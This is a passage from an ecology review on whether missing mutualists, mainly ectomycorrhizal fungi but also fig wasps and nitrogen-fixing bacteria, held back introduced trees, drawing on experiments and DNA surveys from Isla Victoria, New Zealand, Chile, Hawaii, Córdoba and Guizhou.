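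These explanations are difficult to separate using historical records because planting increased the seed and the spores together. In New Zealand, once nurseries had the fungi, people planted pine seedlings widely in the high-country grasslands. Dickie and Smaill think this is how non-native ectomycorrhizal fungi first reached those grasslands, but the same planting also put seed-bearing pines there. They conclude that the deliberate spread of fungi contributed substantially to the later invasions by pines and Douglas-fir. That is plausible, but a graph of wild pines over time would look much the same if only the seed had mattered.

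Some of Mikola's observations are evidence against a long wait for spores. Fungi reached new nurseries so easily that experimenters had to take special precautions to keep their seedlings free of them. But most nurseries had people, vehicles and often other plantations nearby, and Mikola expected infection by airborne spores to become less likely with distance. The nursery observations therefore don't show that fungi would quickly reach a hillside several kilometres from the nearest pine.

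The explanations make different predictions about pine species introduced late, into districts where earlier pines had already filled the soil with suitable fungi. If a lack of spores was the obstacle, a late arrival should start to spread sooner after planting than the earlier species did. If the time to maturity was the obstacle, a late arrival that matures at the same age should take just as long to start spreading. The comparison would need plantings of similar size, but late arrivals were often planted on a much larger scale. A more direct test is to supply fungi to seedlings far from any plantation and see whether they do better, as researchers later did on Isla Victoria.

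Read's explanation probably accounts for part of the delay in places where fungi were scarce. Where Mikola's report of no trouble is correct, as it may be for Chile, that explanation accounts for less of the delay, and maturity and planted area are more likely causes.

### Figs and their wasps

Figs provide a much clearer record, because they depend almost entirely on their pollinators to set seed. The apparent fruit is a hollow chamber lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls in, pollinates the flowers and lays her eggs in some of them. Her daughters mate inside the chamber, pick up pollen and leave to find another fig of the same species. Most fig species have only one or a few species of pollinating wasp, which breed nowhere else. But gardeners can grow many fig species from cuttings, so a species can line a city's streets without ever having set seed there.

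People have introduced about 60 species of fig to Florida. Three had become invasive by the time of Richardson and colleagues' 2000 review: *Ficus altissima*, *F. benghalensis* and *F. microcarpa*. Each became invasive only after its own pollinating wasp had arrived. Florida's two native figs also have their own wasps, but these evidently did not pollinate the introduced species.

The figs without wasps are a comparison group, which the pine records lack. They grew in the same warm climate over the same period, with the same fruit-eating birds to carry any seeds. Changes in land use or weather would have affected all 60 species. The wasps that arrived may not be a random sample, since a wasp is more likely to establish where people have planted many of its trees, and the most heavily planted figs would also have produced the most seed. This bias could explain why these three species spread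 so readily once they had pollinators, but not why they had no seedlings before then, because trees that set no seed produce no seedlings, however many are planted.

The same sequence occurred in New Zealand with two Australian species, the Moreton Bay fig (*Ficus macrophylla*) and the Port Jackson fig (*F. rubiginosa*). Both grew there for many years without setting seed, then began to produce seed and seedlings after their pollinating wasps arrived.

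The evidence for the exact dates is weaker than the evidence for the order of events. A wasp the size of a pinhead can easily arrive unnoticed, and botanists may have looked for one only because they had noticed seedlings. In that case, the recorded arrival date partly depends on the seedlings it is supposed to explain. But anyone can cut open a fig to check for wasps and fertile seeds, even without knowing what year the wasps arrived.

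The African fig *Ficus lutea* does not always need its usual pollinator. When people planted it in South Africa outside its natural range, where that wasp was missing, wasps that normally serve other African figs pollinated it. This was ecological fitting in a partnership that biologists had treated as a textbook case of one-to-one dependence. Other African figs, with their wasps, grew nearby. An Asian fig in Florida had no such neighbours, which may be why substitution failed there. The absence of a fig's own wasp is therefore a good but imperfect sign that the fig will not spread.

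Of the historical cases, the Florida and New Zealand figs come closest to showing that a partner was necessary for an invasion. The plants failed to reproduce despite decades of planting, and the reason is visible inside the fig. Seedlings appeared once the wasps were present, while similar species without wasps still failed to reproduce. The Puerto Rican pines were tested in a better controlled trial, but it measured whether planted trees survived and grew, not whether they spread.

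### Red clover, Leucaena and Casuarina

Red clover in New Zealand is an older and more famous example, but a less clear one. Many honeybees can't reach the nectar in its long, narrow flower tubes. British settlers sowed it for pasture, but it set little seed. After bumblebees from England became established in 1885, the clover set enough seed for farmers to harvest.

The sequence fits and the mechanism is plausible, but the record does not establish that red clover needed bumblebees to naturalise in New Zealand. The clover set a little seed without them, and a perennial that sets even a few seeds may replace itself. New Zealand also already had honeybees, which pollinate some red clover. Farmers were measuring a seed crop, which they sowed again whenever they needed it, and nobody seems to have tracked how fast the clover spread into land they had not sown. The bumblebees made red clover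 much more productive and may have helped it to spread.

The evidence on nitrogen-fixing bacteria also comes mostly from growers. *Leucaena leucocephala*, a small tree from Mexico and Central America that farmers plant for fodder throughout the tropics, forms nodules with only some rhizobia. In soils that lacked them, it formed no nodules until growers inoculated it. Nodules are easy to see on an uprooted plant, so missing rhizobia are better documented than most missing fungi.

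This evidence still doesn't show that the trees needed rhizobia to spread. A legume without nodules can grow if the soil contains enough nitrogen, and a plant that fails to nodulate in one field may find rhizobia in the next. We would also need to know whether uninoculated trees failed to produce surviving offspring. Global data on legumes are better evidence than these scattered trials of how often a shortage of rhizobia stops a species from establishing.

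Casuarinas, trees from Australia, south-east Asia and the Pacific, depend on a different nitrogen-fixing bacterium, *Frankia*, which also lives in root nodules. Foresters have planted them far outside their native range to hold sand dunes and shelter crops. Seedlings there have often lacked nodules until somebody supplied *Frankia*, usually in soil or as crushed nodules from other casuarinas. Both materials can also carry root fungi that casuarinas use, so a tree's recovery doesn't prove that it lacked *Frankia*, although that is the most obvious explanation. Moving soil between pine nurseries leaves the same uncertainty. Here too, the foresters wanted healthy planted trees and had little reason to record whether wild seedlings came up nearby.

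### Failures that nobody recorded

These cases are a biased sample of introduced plants. The Forest Service could count its failures in Puerto Rico because it had set up each attempt as a study. A settler whose pine seedlings turned yellow and died had no reason to write it down and could not have known that a fungus was missing. These gaps make partner limitation look rarer than it was.

Other gaps bias the record in the opposite direction. Mikola noted that scientists publish successful inoculations more readily than failed ones, so trials in which the fungi made no difference are probably under-reported. Few records mention fungi dying in transit, but one forester with experience of tropical Asia estimated that nine in ten shipments failed if they took longer than eight days. If trees stayed sick after receiving dead inoculum, their owner might wrongly conclude that they did not need fungi.

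The partner's arrival is often the worst-documented event. Most countries prohibited or restricted imports of unsterilised soil, and Mikola says that people first brought the fungi to several areas illegally, so they had good reason not to record it. Earlier arrivals came on the roots of potted trees, before anybody knew that the fungi mattered. Foresters and other amateurs later identified many of the mushrooms under the plantations, sometimes incorrectly.

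The surviving records also favour long-lived plants that people look after. A fig grown from a cutting can live in a park for decades without its wasp, so botanists have time to see that it has left no seedlings, and the tree can still be there when the wasp arrives. An annual that needed an equally specialised pollinator would have died out after one season, and it would probably appear in the records, if at all, as seed that somebody once sowed.

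## Experiments with pine seedlings and introduced fungi

Foresters who supplied fungi to failing pines usually changed several other things at the same time, so the effect of the fungi is hard to isolate. An experimenter can isolate it by raising seedlings in one soil, adding fungi to some of them and comparing the two groups. The best-known experiments of this kind come from Isla Victoria, the Argentine island where introduced trees have stayed close to the old plantations. Ecologists there also tested other reasons the trees might not spread, so the lack of fungi can be compared with those explanations.

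### The trees of Isla Victoria

A forestry station opened on the island in 1925 to find useful and attractive trees for the region. According to *Factores que facilitan y retrasan la invasión de coníferas exóticas* (Relva and Nuñez, 2014), the station planted at least 71 conifer species and 47 broadleaved species on about 63 hectares, and made its last plantation around 1940. Many of the conifers are highly invasive in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, so ecologists expected to find them spreading through the native forest.

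They found far fewer trees than they expected. In 2001 they counted every introduced tree, down to the seedlings, in strips of forest between 100 metres and 1 kilometre from the plantations. They found 1,637 trees on 28.73 hectares, about nine in ten of them less than 3 metres tall. Few grew at 500 metres and none beyond 1 kilometre. Douglas-fir and common juniper made up 92.7% of the total.

The juniper belongs to the cypress family, which doesn't need the ectomycorrhizal fungi that pines depend on, but nobody found juniper beyond 1 kilometre either. A lack of these fungi therefore can't be the only thing that keeps introduced trees near the plantations.

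### Seedlings in soil from near and far

In *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008) reported greenhouse and field experiments on the island, which they published in full the following year. In the greenhouse, they grew seedlings in soil from near the plantations and in soil from far away, and added fungal inoculum to some pots.

In soil collected far from the plantations, seedlings with inoculum grew three times as much as seedlings without it. When no inoculum was added, soil from near the plantations produced four times as many colonised seedlings and five times as many species of fungus as soil from farther away. Adding inoculum raised both the chance of colonisation and the number of fungal species. In the field experiments, seedlings also established and grew better close to the plantations.

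The threefold difference is the most useful of these results because both groups of seedlings grew in the same soil. But the inoculum, like the foresters' soil and litter, may have introduced more than fungi.

The soil far from the plantations contained some fungi, but not many. Fungi colonised a few seedlings there without help, and the most common ones were different from those near the plantations, probably because some species disperse better than others. In the legume model's terms, the background supply of partners was low but above zero. Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff therefore wrote that poor dispersal of the fungi "may be retarding the invasion", a weaker claim than saying that it prevents one.

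A greenhouse experiment can't measure how many of the small seedlings would survive to produce cones. It also protects seedlings from the droughts that Mikola blamed for many deaths, so it may understate the effect on survival. However, the *Pinus ponderosa* study that Moles and colleagues cite found no significant harm to seedlings with fewer fungi.

### Seed-eaters, deer and the number of trees planted

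Nuñez, Simberloff and Relva (2007), in *Biotic resistance by seed predators could halt plant invasions*, found that seeds were also more likely to be eaten far from the plantations than close by. They worked on the island, where people had introduced 60% of the world's known invasive species of the pine family. Native rodents and birds ate more seeds of introduced species than of native ones, possibly because the introduced seeds were larger.

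Seed-eaters and missing fungi would therefore produce the same pattern, with many young trees near the plantation and few farther out. Seed-eaters cannot explain the greenhouse results because they had no access to the pots, but they may account for much of the pattern in the forest. Moyano (2019), in *The interplay between propagule pressure, seed predation and ectomycorrhizal fungi*, argues that testing such explanations one at a time may hinder our understanding of why some species invade and others fail. A combined test would protect one group of seeds from animals, give fungi to a second, do both for a third, and leave a fourth untreated.

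If anything, deer helped the introduced trees. People brought red deer and fallow deer to the island in the same period as the trees. To test whether heavy browsing could have held back the young introduced conifers, ecologists set out saplings of two native and two introduced species at 38 feeding stations. After ten weeks, deer had browsed 80% of the native cypresses but only 20% of the Douglas-firs. They had eaten 25% of the branches on coihue, a native southern beech, and 4% of those on ponderosa pine.

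In a second experiment, ecologists fenced deer out of five plots of 400 square metres and left five neighbouring plots open. Four years later, the fenced and open plots had similar numbers of young cypresses and young Douglas-firs. But where deer could browse, the native trees grew much less in height than the introduced ones. Deer may therefore give Douglas-fir an advantage over native trees, although four years was too short to show whether this leads to more Douglas-firs.

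The number of trees planted is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff, in *Propagule pressure hypothesis not supported by an 80-year experiment*, compared planting records for 18 species with the 2001 survey. The number of seedlings planted explained about 16% of the variation in how many trees had established outside the plantations, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The number of years of planting explained no more of the variation, and the number of areas planted explained only 4%.

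The foresters planted about 67,900 Scots pines in three areas over 16 years, more than any other species, but few have established. An introduced aphid had badly damaged the few that the surveyors saw, and fungi would be unlikely to help trees in that condition.

But the comparison is too small to rule out a moderate effect of planting effort. Only two of the 18 species had become common outside the plantations, and one was the juniper. Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff also acknowledge that conifers may begin to invade only after people have planted millions of trees, rather than thousands. Across the southern hemisphere, the first records of invading conifers closely followed the start of large-scale forestry, even where people had planted smaller numbers long before.

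*Multiple hypotheses explain Pinaceae invasion on Isla Victoria, Argentina* (Nuñez, 2011) concludes that seed predation and the lack of fungi may both impede the invasion, that deer seem to help it, and that planting effort and species traits matter little. The finding about traits may not hold, since a later dataset from Patagonian forests is titled *Taller trees with higher seed output are more likely to invade*.

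Some observations still fit a shortage of fungi better than a shortage of seed. *How are monospecific stands of invasive trees formed* describes a dense stand of Douglas-fir in a national park that ends abruptly about 100 metres from the planted trees. Seed supply should decline gradually with distance, so it only partly explains the abrupt edge. A threshold in the supply of fungi could produce that edge, as in the distance model, but nobody has established the cause.

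### Living spores in the dung of boar and deer

The spores of fungi that fruit underground do not spread well by wind. These fungi give off smells that attract mammals, which dig them up, eat them and leave the spores in their dung. Nuñez and colleagues tested whether introduced mammals on Isla Victoria carry living spores in this way.

In the autumn and spring of 2008 they collected fresh boar and deer dung in native forest within 200 metres of the plantations. They dried it, sanded off the outer millimetre in case spores had landed on it after the animal left, and ground it up. They added 5 millilitres to each pot of island soil, which they had sterilised twice with pressurised steam. Each pot held one Douglas-fir or ponderosa pine seedling grown from surface-sterilised seed. There were 40 pots for each combination of animal and tree, and 40 control pots with sterilised dung. The seedlings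 grew for nine months.

| Seedlings colonised, out of 40 | Boar dung | Deer dung |
|---|---|---|
| Ponderosa pine | 13 | 7 |
| Douglas-fir | 15 | 6 |

Overall, fungi colonised 35% of the seedlings with boar dung and 16% of those with deer dung (the paper's summary gives approximate figures of 30% and 15%). These percentages count dead seedlings as uncolonised. No seedling in the control pots acquired any fungi, so the spores must have come from inside the dung, not the greenhouse.

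The researchers identified seven species of fungus on the roots, none native to the region. About 70% of the identifications were of *Rhizopogon*, a genus that fruits underground and partners almost exclusively with the pine family. Every species found on more than one seedling came from both boar and deer.

Native mice, which might also have been carrying spores, were scarce near the plantations. The researchers caught one in 900 trap-days. The same crew leader, using the same method in a mainland forest a kilometre away, caught about 27 a day.

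### Why the dung experiment does not show that boar caused the spread

The experiment showed that boar and deer dung contains spores that can colonise pines. The researchers collected the dung near the plantations, where they were most likely to find the fungi and where seedlings were least likely to need them. Boar elsewhere walk 1 to 12 kilometres a day, so they could well carry spores much farther, but the researchers did not measure how far they do or check whether the dung reaches places where pines lack fungi. They also did not test dispersal by wind, which probably carries some of the other fungi on the seedlings, such as *Suillus*.

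The dates are also evidence against boar as the original cause. Boar reached the island only in 1999, apparently by swimming. Two years later, ecologists counted the 1,637 introduced trees outside the plantations, and some were already more than 3 metres tall. At most, boar could have sped up an invasion already under way.

Moyano, Simberloff and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing tree invasion on Isla Victoria*, compared the original survey with the forest ten years later and found that the invasion had grown. But the first wild trees were ten years older by then, and more of them would have been producing seed. Boar also dig up the ground as they feed, and Relva and Nuñez cite evidence that this digging by itself helps introduced plants establish. An increase in Douglas-fir after the boar arrived could therefore be due to digging, fungal spores, more seed or a combination.

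Deer also complicate the case for boar, because they have lived all over the island since the planting period and their dung contains the same fungi. If the pines needed only a mammal to carry spores into the forest, deer had decades to do so. Boar may be better carriers, since fungi from their dung colonised about twice as many seedlings as fungi from the same volume of deer dung, and boar are known to search for underground fungi. But the two species would then differ only in degree, and the difference would depend on how much dung each leaves and where.

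A fencing experiment could separate the effect of the fungi that boar bring from the effect of their digging. Ecologists would sow the same number of pine seeds in fenced and open plots far from any plantation, and add fungal spores to half the plots of each type. The added spores should make up for the absence of boar if boar matter mainly because they bring fungi, but not if their digging matters more.

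### Deer and possums in New Zealand

*Novel interactions between non-native mammals and fungi facilitate establishment of invasive pines* (2015) describes a similar experiment in New Zealand, which tested droppings from European red deer and Australian brushtail possums on *Pinus contorta* and Douglas-fir, and also on the native silver beech. The droppings contained spores and DNA from both native and introduced fungi.

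*Rhizopogon* and *Suillus* from the droppings of both animals colonised the conifer seedlings. The native fungi and the fly agaric did not, although video and DNA evidence showed that the animals had been eating them. The beech seedlings acquired no fungi.

Finding a fungus's DNA in dung is therefore poor evidence that the animal is spreading it. Some spores may die during digestion, and others may fail to germinate beside a young root. The beech result is harder to interpret, because beech seedlings in pots might be slow to take up fungi from any source. In a forest, they might also acquire fungi from the roots of older beeches. But in this experiment, the mammals helped only the introduced trees.

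The result is more surprising because the possum comes from a continent with no native pines. It shares no evolutionary history with the trees or their fungi, but it can still carry the fungi's spores to the trees. A region without the animals that disperse these fungi in their native range may therefore have other animals that can disperse them.

### What remains in the soil after the pines have gone

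Removing pines from a hillside doesn't necessarily remove their fungi. Dickie, St John and colleagues (2013), in *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal result in multiple mechanisms*, studied this at Craigieburn, in the mountains of New Zealand's South Island. *Pinus contorta* had been invading the grassland and shrubland there since at least 1975. In some places managers had pulled up the pines as seedlings. In others they had cut them as saplings, left them to form a closed forest, or felled a closed forest about three years before the study.

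The researchers took intact soil cores from 24 plots and planted them with seedlings of six species, three of which can partner with ectomycorrhizal fungi. They grew the seedlings in a greenhouse for five months, then examined the roots.

| Treatment of the pines on the plot | Douglas-fir seedlings colonised | *Pinus contorta* seedlings colonised |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled up as seedlings | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
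| Cut as saplings | 0 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Left to form closed forest | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Felled after forming closed forest | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Closed pine forest, standing or felled, seems to have made a large difference to whether fungi colonised Douglas-fir seedlings. They colonised 5 of the 11 seedlings in soil from plots with such forest and none of the 12 in soil from the other plots. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0055 for this contrast, but that combines the four treatments into two groups, and the test across all four was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.014 for the combined contrast.

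The evidence from the felled plots alone is weaker. It rests on two colonised seedlings out of five, and the same exact test, comparing these five with the 12 seedlings from the controlled plots, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The fungi could plausibly have outlived the trees by three years, since some spores last longer than that in soil, but showing how often this happens would take a larger trial.

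*Pinus contorta* seedlings acquired ectomycorrhizal fungi in nearly all the soils, so the presence of pines on a plot made no detectable difference. Dickie and colleagues suggest that long-lived *Rhizopogon* spores had spread across the whole site from adjacent pine plantations. Many *Rhizopogon* species colonize only certain hosts, which would explain why spores that suited the pine did not help Douglas-fir. The third species, the native shrub kānuka, acquired no ectomycorrhizal fungi in any of the soils.

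Whether the fungi made the hillside better for Douglas-fir is less clear. Seedlings with more of their roots colonised were larger and contained more phosphorus, but a seedling that grows well for other reasons also has more roots for a fungus to colonise. Douglas-fir seedlings were not significantly larger in the soils where colonisation was more common. Felling had also raised nitrate to at least 14 times the level in the other plots, and introduced grasses had taken over much of the ground, where they might well smother tree seedlings.

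The Craigieburn results also fit poorly with those from Isla Victoria. In New Zealand, fungi colonised Douglas-fir seedlings less readily than *Pinus contorta* seedlings. Yet on Isla Victoria, Douglas-fir is the most invasive member of the pine family, while *Pinus contorta* has hardly spread. The fungi in the two places may differ, but how easily a conifer's seedlings are colonised seems a poor basis for predicting whether it will invade.

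A more recent trial suggests that soil also affects seedlings in other ways. *Plant-soil feedback from non-native communities increases pine invasion and re-invasion potential* (2025) tested *Pinus contorta* in soils that had each held a different mixture of plants. The seedlings grew largest in soils that had held pines, grasses or other introduced plants. Seedlings in soil that had held pines had about 20% fewer species of ectomycorrhizal fungus on their roots than those in soil that had not, so larger seedlings did not depend on having more species of fungus. The earlier pines may have left behind a few particularly good fungal partners, or the soil may have suited the seedlings for reasons unrelated to fungi, as it presumably did where grasses had grown.

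### Local fungi in a region with native pines

Isla Victoria and Craigieburn are in regions without native pines. In southern China, where pines are native, the soil may already contain fungal partners for an introduced pine. In *Factors influencing successful establishment of exotic Pinus radiata seedlings* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on abandoned farmland in Guizhou province, about a kilometre from a forest of the native *Pinus massoniana*.

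In 2018 researchers planted seedlings of *Pinus radiata*, a Californian species. Some already had the edible fungus *Lactarius deliciosus* on their roots, and others had received no fungus. The researchers planted native pines alongside for comparison.

| | Trees planted | Alive after one year | Mean height after three years (six trees each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. radiata* with *L. deliciosus* | 34 | 94.1% | 203 cm |
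| *P. radiata* without it | 10 | 90% | 171 cm |
| Native *P. massoniana* | 24 | 58.3% | 118 cm |

The two groups of *P. radiata* did not differ significantly in height or in the nutrients in their needles. The roots of the trees without *L. deliciosus* had acquired local species of *Suillus*, mainly the cosmopolitan *Suillus placidus*. The trees therefore did not need the introduced *L. deliciosus* to establish at this site.

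The samples are too small to show that inoculation made no difference. Only ten trees were left uninoculated, and one more death would have lowered their survival to 80%. The trial also followed planted trees for three years and did not measure whether they spread. But judging from the uninoculated trees in Puerto Rico, pines that lacked fungal partners should have done much worse.

Wang and colleagues also raised seedlings in soil from beside the plantation. After six months, *Suillus* had colonised about a quarter of the root tips of *P. radiata*. Seedlings in sterilised soil had no fungi, but their shoots weighed almost as much, 0.44 grams against 0.48. Heating soil can release nutrients, which may have made up for the missing fungi. A pot trial of a few months can therefore fail to show that a tree without fungi would later die on a poor site, so this result is weaker evidence than the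 threefold difference on Isla Victoria.

### Keeping the fungi out

Withholding fungi is most likely to prevent an invasion where pines are not native and have not yet been imported. *Tree invasions and biosecurity* reports that none of the many local ectomycorrhizal fungi in the southern hemisphere were suitable for establishing pine plantations. In such a region, controls on soil and potted plants could stop pines from spreading even if people brought in the seed. The same controls would not have stopped pines in Guizhou, where *Suillus* was already in the soil.

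The drawback of withholding the fungi is that people usually import pines because they want them to grow. Pine plantations need the fungi to stay healthy, so a country that chooses to plant pines for timber is in effect choosing to import the fungi too. People can then still choose to keep the fungi out only in places the plantations have not reached, such as remote islands and isolated valleys. They can refuse nursery stock with soil on its roots and try to keep out boar and other animals that might bring spores.

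Withholding the fungi does much less once they have spread. At Craigieburn, fungi that can partner with *Pinus contorta* were present even in most of the soils where managers had never let a pine grow beyond the seedling stage. Several kinds of mammal can also bring in more spores. Keeping out further species of fungus would do little to stop a pine that already has one good partner, though it might still help stop a tree that needs different fungi, such as Douglas-fir.

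Relva and Nuñez recommend reducing the numbers of introduced deer and boar on Isla Victoria. This is easier to justify as a way to protect native plants than as a way to stop conifers, because fencing out deer for four years made no difference to the number of young Douglas-firs. They also warn that removing animals that have lived there for decades could have complicated effects. They prefer to keep the forest as undisturbed as possible, since its seed-eating rodents and birds already seem to hold the conifers back.

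Nunez, Dimarco and colleagues (2017) argue for controlling invasive members of the pine family early, and the fungi may be another reason to do so. In the Craigieburn soils, Douglas-fir acquired no fungi where managers had removed *Pinus contorta* as seedlings or saplings, but it acquired some where they had felled the pines only after a closed forest had formed. If larger trials confirm this, removing one invader early would also make it harder for the next one to establish.

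## DNA surveys of the fungi on invading pines

A pot experiment shows which fungi can colonise a pine seedling. To find out which ones actually live on invading pines in the wild, ecologists dig up the trees' roots and identify the fungi from their DNA. Mushrooms are a poorer guide, because a mushroom beside a pine may be growing from the roots of another tree.

### From a root tip to a species count

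An ectomycorrhizal fungus makes the tips of fine roots swell and often changes their colour. Researchers sort the tips under a microscope by colour, texture and branching, and extract DNA from one or two of each kind. They copy and read a short stretch of fungal DNA, the internal transcribed spacer. This stretch differs between most species but varies little within each, so mycologists use it as the standard barcode for fungi.

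Researchers usually count DNA sequences that are at least 97% alike as one species, so two sequences of 600 letters can differ in up to 18 places and still belong to the same group. They name each group by finding its closest match in a reference database. The 97% limit is a convention that can lump two related species together or split a variable one, so the groups only approximate species.

Fungal DNA from a living root tip is good evidence that the tree has formed a partnership with the fungus. DNA from soil is weaker evidence, because it can come from dormant spores, dead fungi or fungi on the roots of a neighbouring tree. Neither shows how the tree would have fared without the fungus. Seedlings that found no partner have usually died and rotted before anyone takes samples, so a survey of established pines will find fungi on nearly all of them, even where most seedlings died for lack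 of fungi.

### Four fungi at Coyhaique

Hayward and colleagues based their claim that one fungus can be enough for pines to invade on a survey near Coyhaique, in Chilean Patagonia. Chile's forestry service began planting conifers there in the 1970s, eventually on more than 43,000 hectares. As far as the researchers know, the service never deliberately added fungi. The fungi may have arrived on seeds or seedlings, or spread from places where foresters had inoculated the soil. This fits Mikola's report that Chile had no trouble from a lack of suitable fungi.

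*Pinus contorta* was the only conifer invading the site. It had spread from a plantation established in about 1981 and reached a density of 10,000 trees per hectare within 100 metres of the plantation's edge, but was very scarce beyond 900 metres.

The researchers sampled 104 trees, 25 inside the plantation and 79 along two lines running downwind from it for about 800 metres. They followed a thick root outwards on opposite sides of each trunk until they reached a cluster of fine roots, so they knew which tree the fine roots belonged to. They took about 20 centimetres of fine root per tree and extracted DNA from 445 root tips, of which 296 gave a result, leaving usable data for 71 trees. The failures probably came from dying roots, and the trees without data were scattered across the site, so their loss is unlikely to have distorted the pattern.

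The researchers found four fungi on the 71 trees: *Suillus luteus*, *Hebeloma mesophaeum*, a species of *Tomentella* and a member of the family Hydnaceae. Each appeared more than three times, and the number of species levelled off as the researchers sampled more trees, so they probably missed few. Forests in the native range of pines can contain several hundred species, even within a small area.

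All four fungi grew both inside and outside the plantation, but only *S. luteus* was common far from it. *S. luteus* was on every wild tree with usable data except the five closest to the plantation, which were all within 65 metres. Nobody found *Hebeloma* or the Hydnaceae species beyond 400 metres, and *Tomentella* occurred on only two neighbouring trees far from the plantation. Most trees beyond 250 metres had only *S. luteus*.

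To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers reshuffled the fungi among the trees 5,000 times on a computer. For 25 trees, the average distance to trees with other fungi was greater than expected by chance. Among wild trees, distance affected the number of species per tree less clearly than it affected which species were present. The number fell with distance when the researchers included the plantation (p = 0.024), but not among the wild trees alone (p above 0.47).

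### Why *Suillus luteus* travels well

*Suillus* fungi produce unusually large crops of mushrooms, and animals eat them and disperse the spores. The spores can still colonise roots after travelling far, and they form a lasting spore bank, so a pine seed can arrive years after the fungus. Once the seed germinates, *Suillus* colonises the young roots quickly.

These traits also make *Suillus* an early coloniser in its native range, where it is important to pines growing on newly opened ground. Hayward and colleagues report that it occurs almost everywhere people have planted pines and looked for it. Most places with pine plantations may therefore already have a fungus that can spread with the trees beyond the plantations.

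### Whether one fungus was enough

The survey shows that pines can establish hundreds of metres from a plantation with *S. luteus* as their only detected partner, but twenty centimetres of root is a small sample of a tree. If a second fungus occupied one in ten clusters of fine roots, sampling two clusters would miss it on 81% of trees. The chance of missing it on all of 20 such trees would be about 1.5%. The survey could therefore easily have missed a second partner on one tree, but is unlikely to have missed one that most of the distant trees shared.

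It is less certain whether *S. luteus* alone can support a pine until it produces seed. Hayward and colleagues write only that the distant trees "may be capable of surviving to reproductive age" without other fungi. The plantation supplied the seed for the invasion, and its trees had access to all four species, so the survey doesn't show a pine population sustaining itself on one fungus. To show that, researchers would have to follow distant trees until they bore cones, check that they had acquired no other fungus, and see whether their offspring also survived.

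*S. luteus* was probably not the only suitable partner at the site, because the five trees without it had presumably established with one of the other fungi. Without *S. luteus*, pines might still have spread near the plantation, but probably not as far.

### Hawaii and the grasslands of Córdoba

Hawaii has no native pines either. Hynson, Merckx and colleagues (2013), in *Identities and distributions of the co-invading ectomycorrhizal fungal symbionts of exotic pines*, found that trees there had fewer fungal species on average the farther they were from plantations, and that *Suillus* dominated outside the plantations. According to Hayward and colleagues, the Hawaiian survey found 24 species, but only four on trees more than 250 metres from a plantation. The climate and most of the pine species differed from those at Coyhaique, so the dominance of *Suillus* is unlikely to be peculiar to one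 site.

A survey in the mountain grasslands of Córdoba, in central Argentina, had quite different results. Slash and loblolly pines began spreading there in the early 1990s from plantations the government had encouraged with tax benefits. For *Co-invading ectomycorrhizal fungal succession in pine-invaded mountain grasslands*, Milani, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022) sampled 25 mature wild pines up to 1,200 metres from the old plantations, 15 planted pines and seven wild seedlings. They also tested grassland soil far from any pine.

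| | Coyhaique | Hawaii | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Root tips from 71 trees | 520 samples from four conifer species | Roots and soil of 40 adult trees, seven seedlings, grassland soil |
| Fungal groups in all | 4 | 24 | 113 |
| Groups outside plantations | 4 | 18 | 86 |
| Far from plantations | Mostly *S. luteus* alone | Four species beyond 250 m | No clear change around mature trees up to 1,200 m |

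The totals are not directly comparable. Soil DNA adds fungi that may never have colonised a pine. In Córdoba, *S. luteus* was the most abundant fungus in the soil, but the researchers did not find it on any roots. The researchers could not identify another 35 of the 113 groups from DNA and told them apart by the appearance of the root tips, so some may be duplicates. Milani and colleagues reported 47 groups in an earlier preprint rather than 86, presumably because they processed the data differently.

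At equal sampling effort, the wild trees had about 41 groups of fungi and the plantations about 42, a difference that was not significant. The raw counts were 86 and 43 because the researchers had sampled more wild trees. On the roots alone, the plantations had more groups. Even so, invading pines in Córdoba clearly had many more fungal partners than those at Coyhaique.

Tree age seems to explain part of the contrast. In Córdoba, *Suillus* and its relative *Rhizopogon* were abundant only on pines up to about ten years old, while *Amanita*, the genus of the fly agaric, was common on older ones. In most invasions the youngest trees are also the farthest from the plantation, so an effect of age can look like an effect of distance. Córdoba has mature pines at all distances, so Milani and colleagues could separate the two. They found that age affected which fungi a tree had, while distance had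 no significant effect. Age doesn't obviously explain the pattern at Coyhaique, where Hayward and colleagues tested for an effect of age and found none.

Distance still mattered in the grassland soil without pines. Some fungi were more frequent about 150 metres from the plantations than about 850 metres away, whereas *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* were frequent at both distances. A tree that lives for 20 years has time to acquire fungi that are slow to arrive, so sampling mature pines cannot show whether seedlings had enough fungi, as Milani and colleagues acknowledge.

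### Whether more fungi make an invasion faster

Additional fungi could speed up an invasion by making a seedling more likely to find at least one partner. How much they help depends on how widespread the existing fungi are. Suppose one fungus has reached 90% of the places where seeds land, and a second, spreading independently, has reached 30%. If a seedling needs only one of them, the second raises the share of seedlings with a partner from 90% to 93%. If the first has reached only 20% of places, the second raises the share from 20% to 44%. Further species should therefore add little to establishment where *S. luteus* is widespread.

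They might still help trees grow faster and produce cones sooner, since fungi differ in the nutrients they can extract from soil. Hayward and colleagues suggest that fungi without the traits of *Suillus* may support only slower invasions, or may need to invade alongside others that make up for what they lack. None of the three surveys measured whether trees with more fungal species grew or reproduced faster. The pot trial in which *Pinus contorta* seedlings grew larger with fewer species is slight evidence against a simple benefit from variety.

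There is better evidence that a rich set of fungi follows the trees. Fungi without long-lived spores cannot survive in the soil until a pine arrives, so they depend on trees that are already growing. Hayward and colleagues argue that *S. luteus* may let the first pines establish, which then allows these fungi to colonize. In Córdoba, mature wild pines support their own mushrooms and become new sources of spores. An old invasion will therefore tend to have more pines and more fungi, whether or not the additional fungi affected its speed.

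Repeated surveys could show whether the number of fungal species rises before or after the pines start spreading faster. A stronger test would be to add either one species or several to plots far from any plantation, keeping the total number of spores the same, and count the trees that survive and bear cones.

The answer affects a proposal to supply plantations with fungi other than the suilloid fungi (*Suillus* and *Rhizopogon*), so that pines would grow well without a partner that spreads easily. Milani and colleagues doubt that this would prevent or even reduce invasions, because other fungi could take the place of the suilloids. Their best candidate is *Sistotrema*, which was common in grassland soil both near to and far from the plantations and also grew with pines under about five years old. The argument is weaker for fungi found mainly on older trees, since these may not help an isolated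 seedling.

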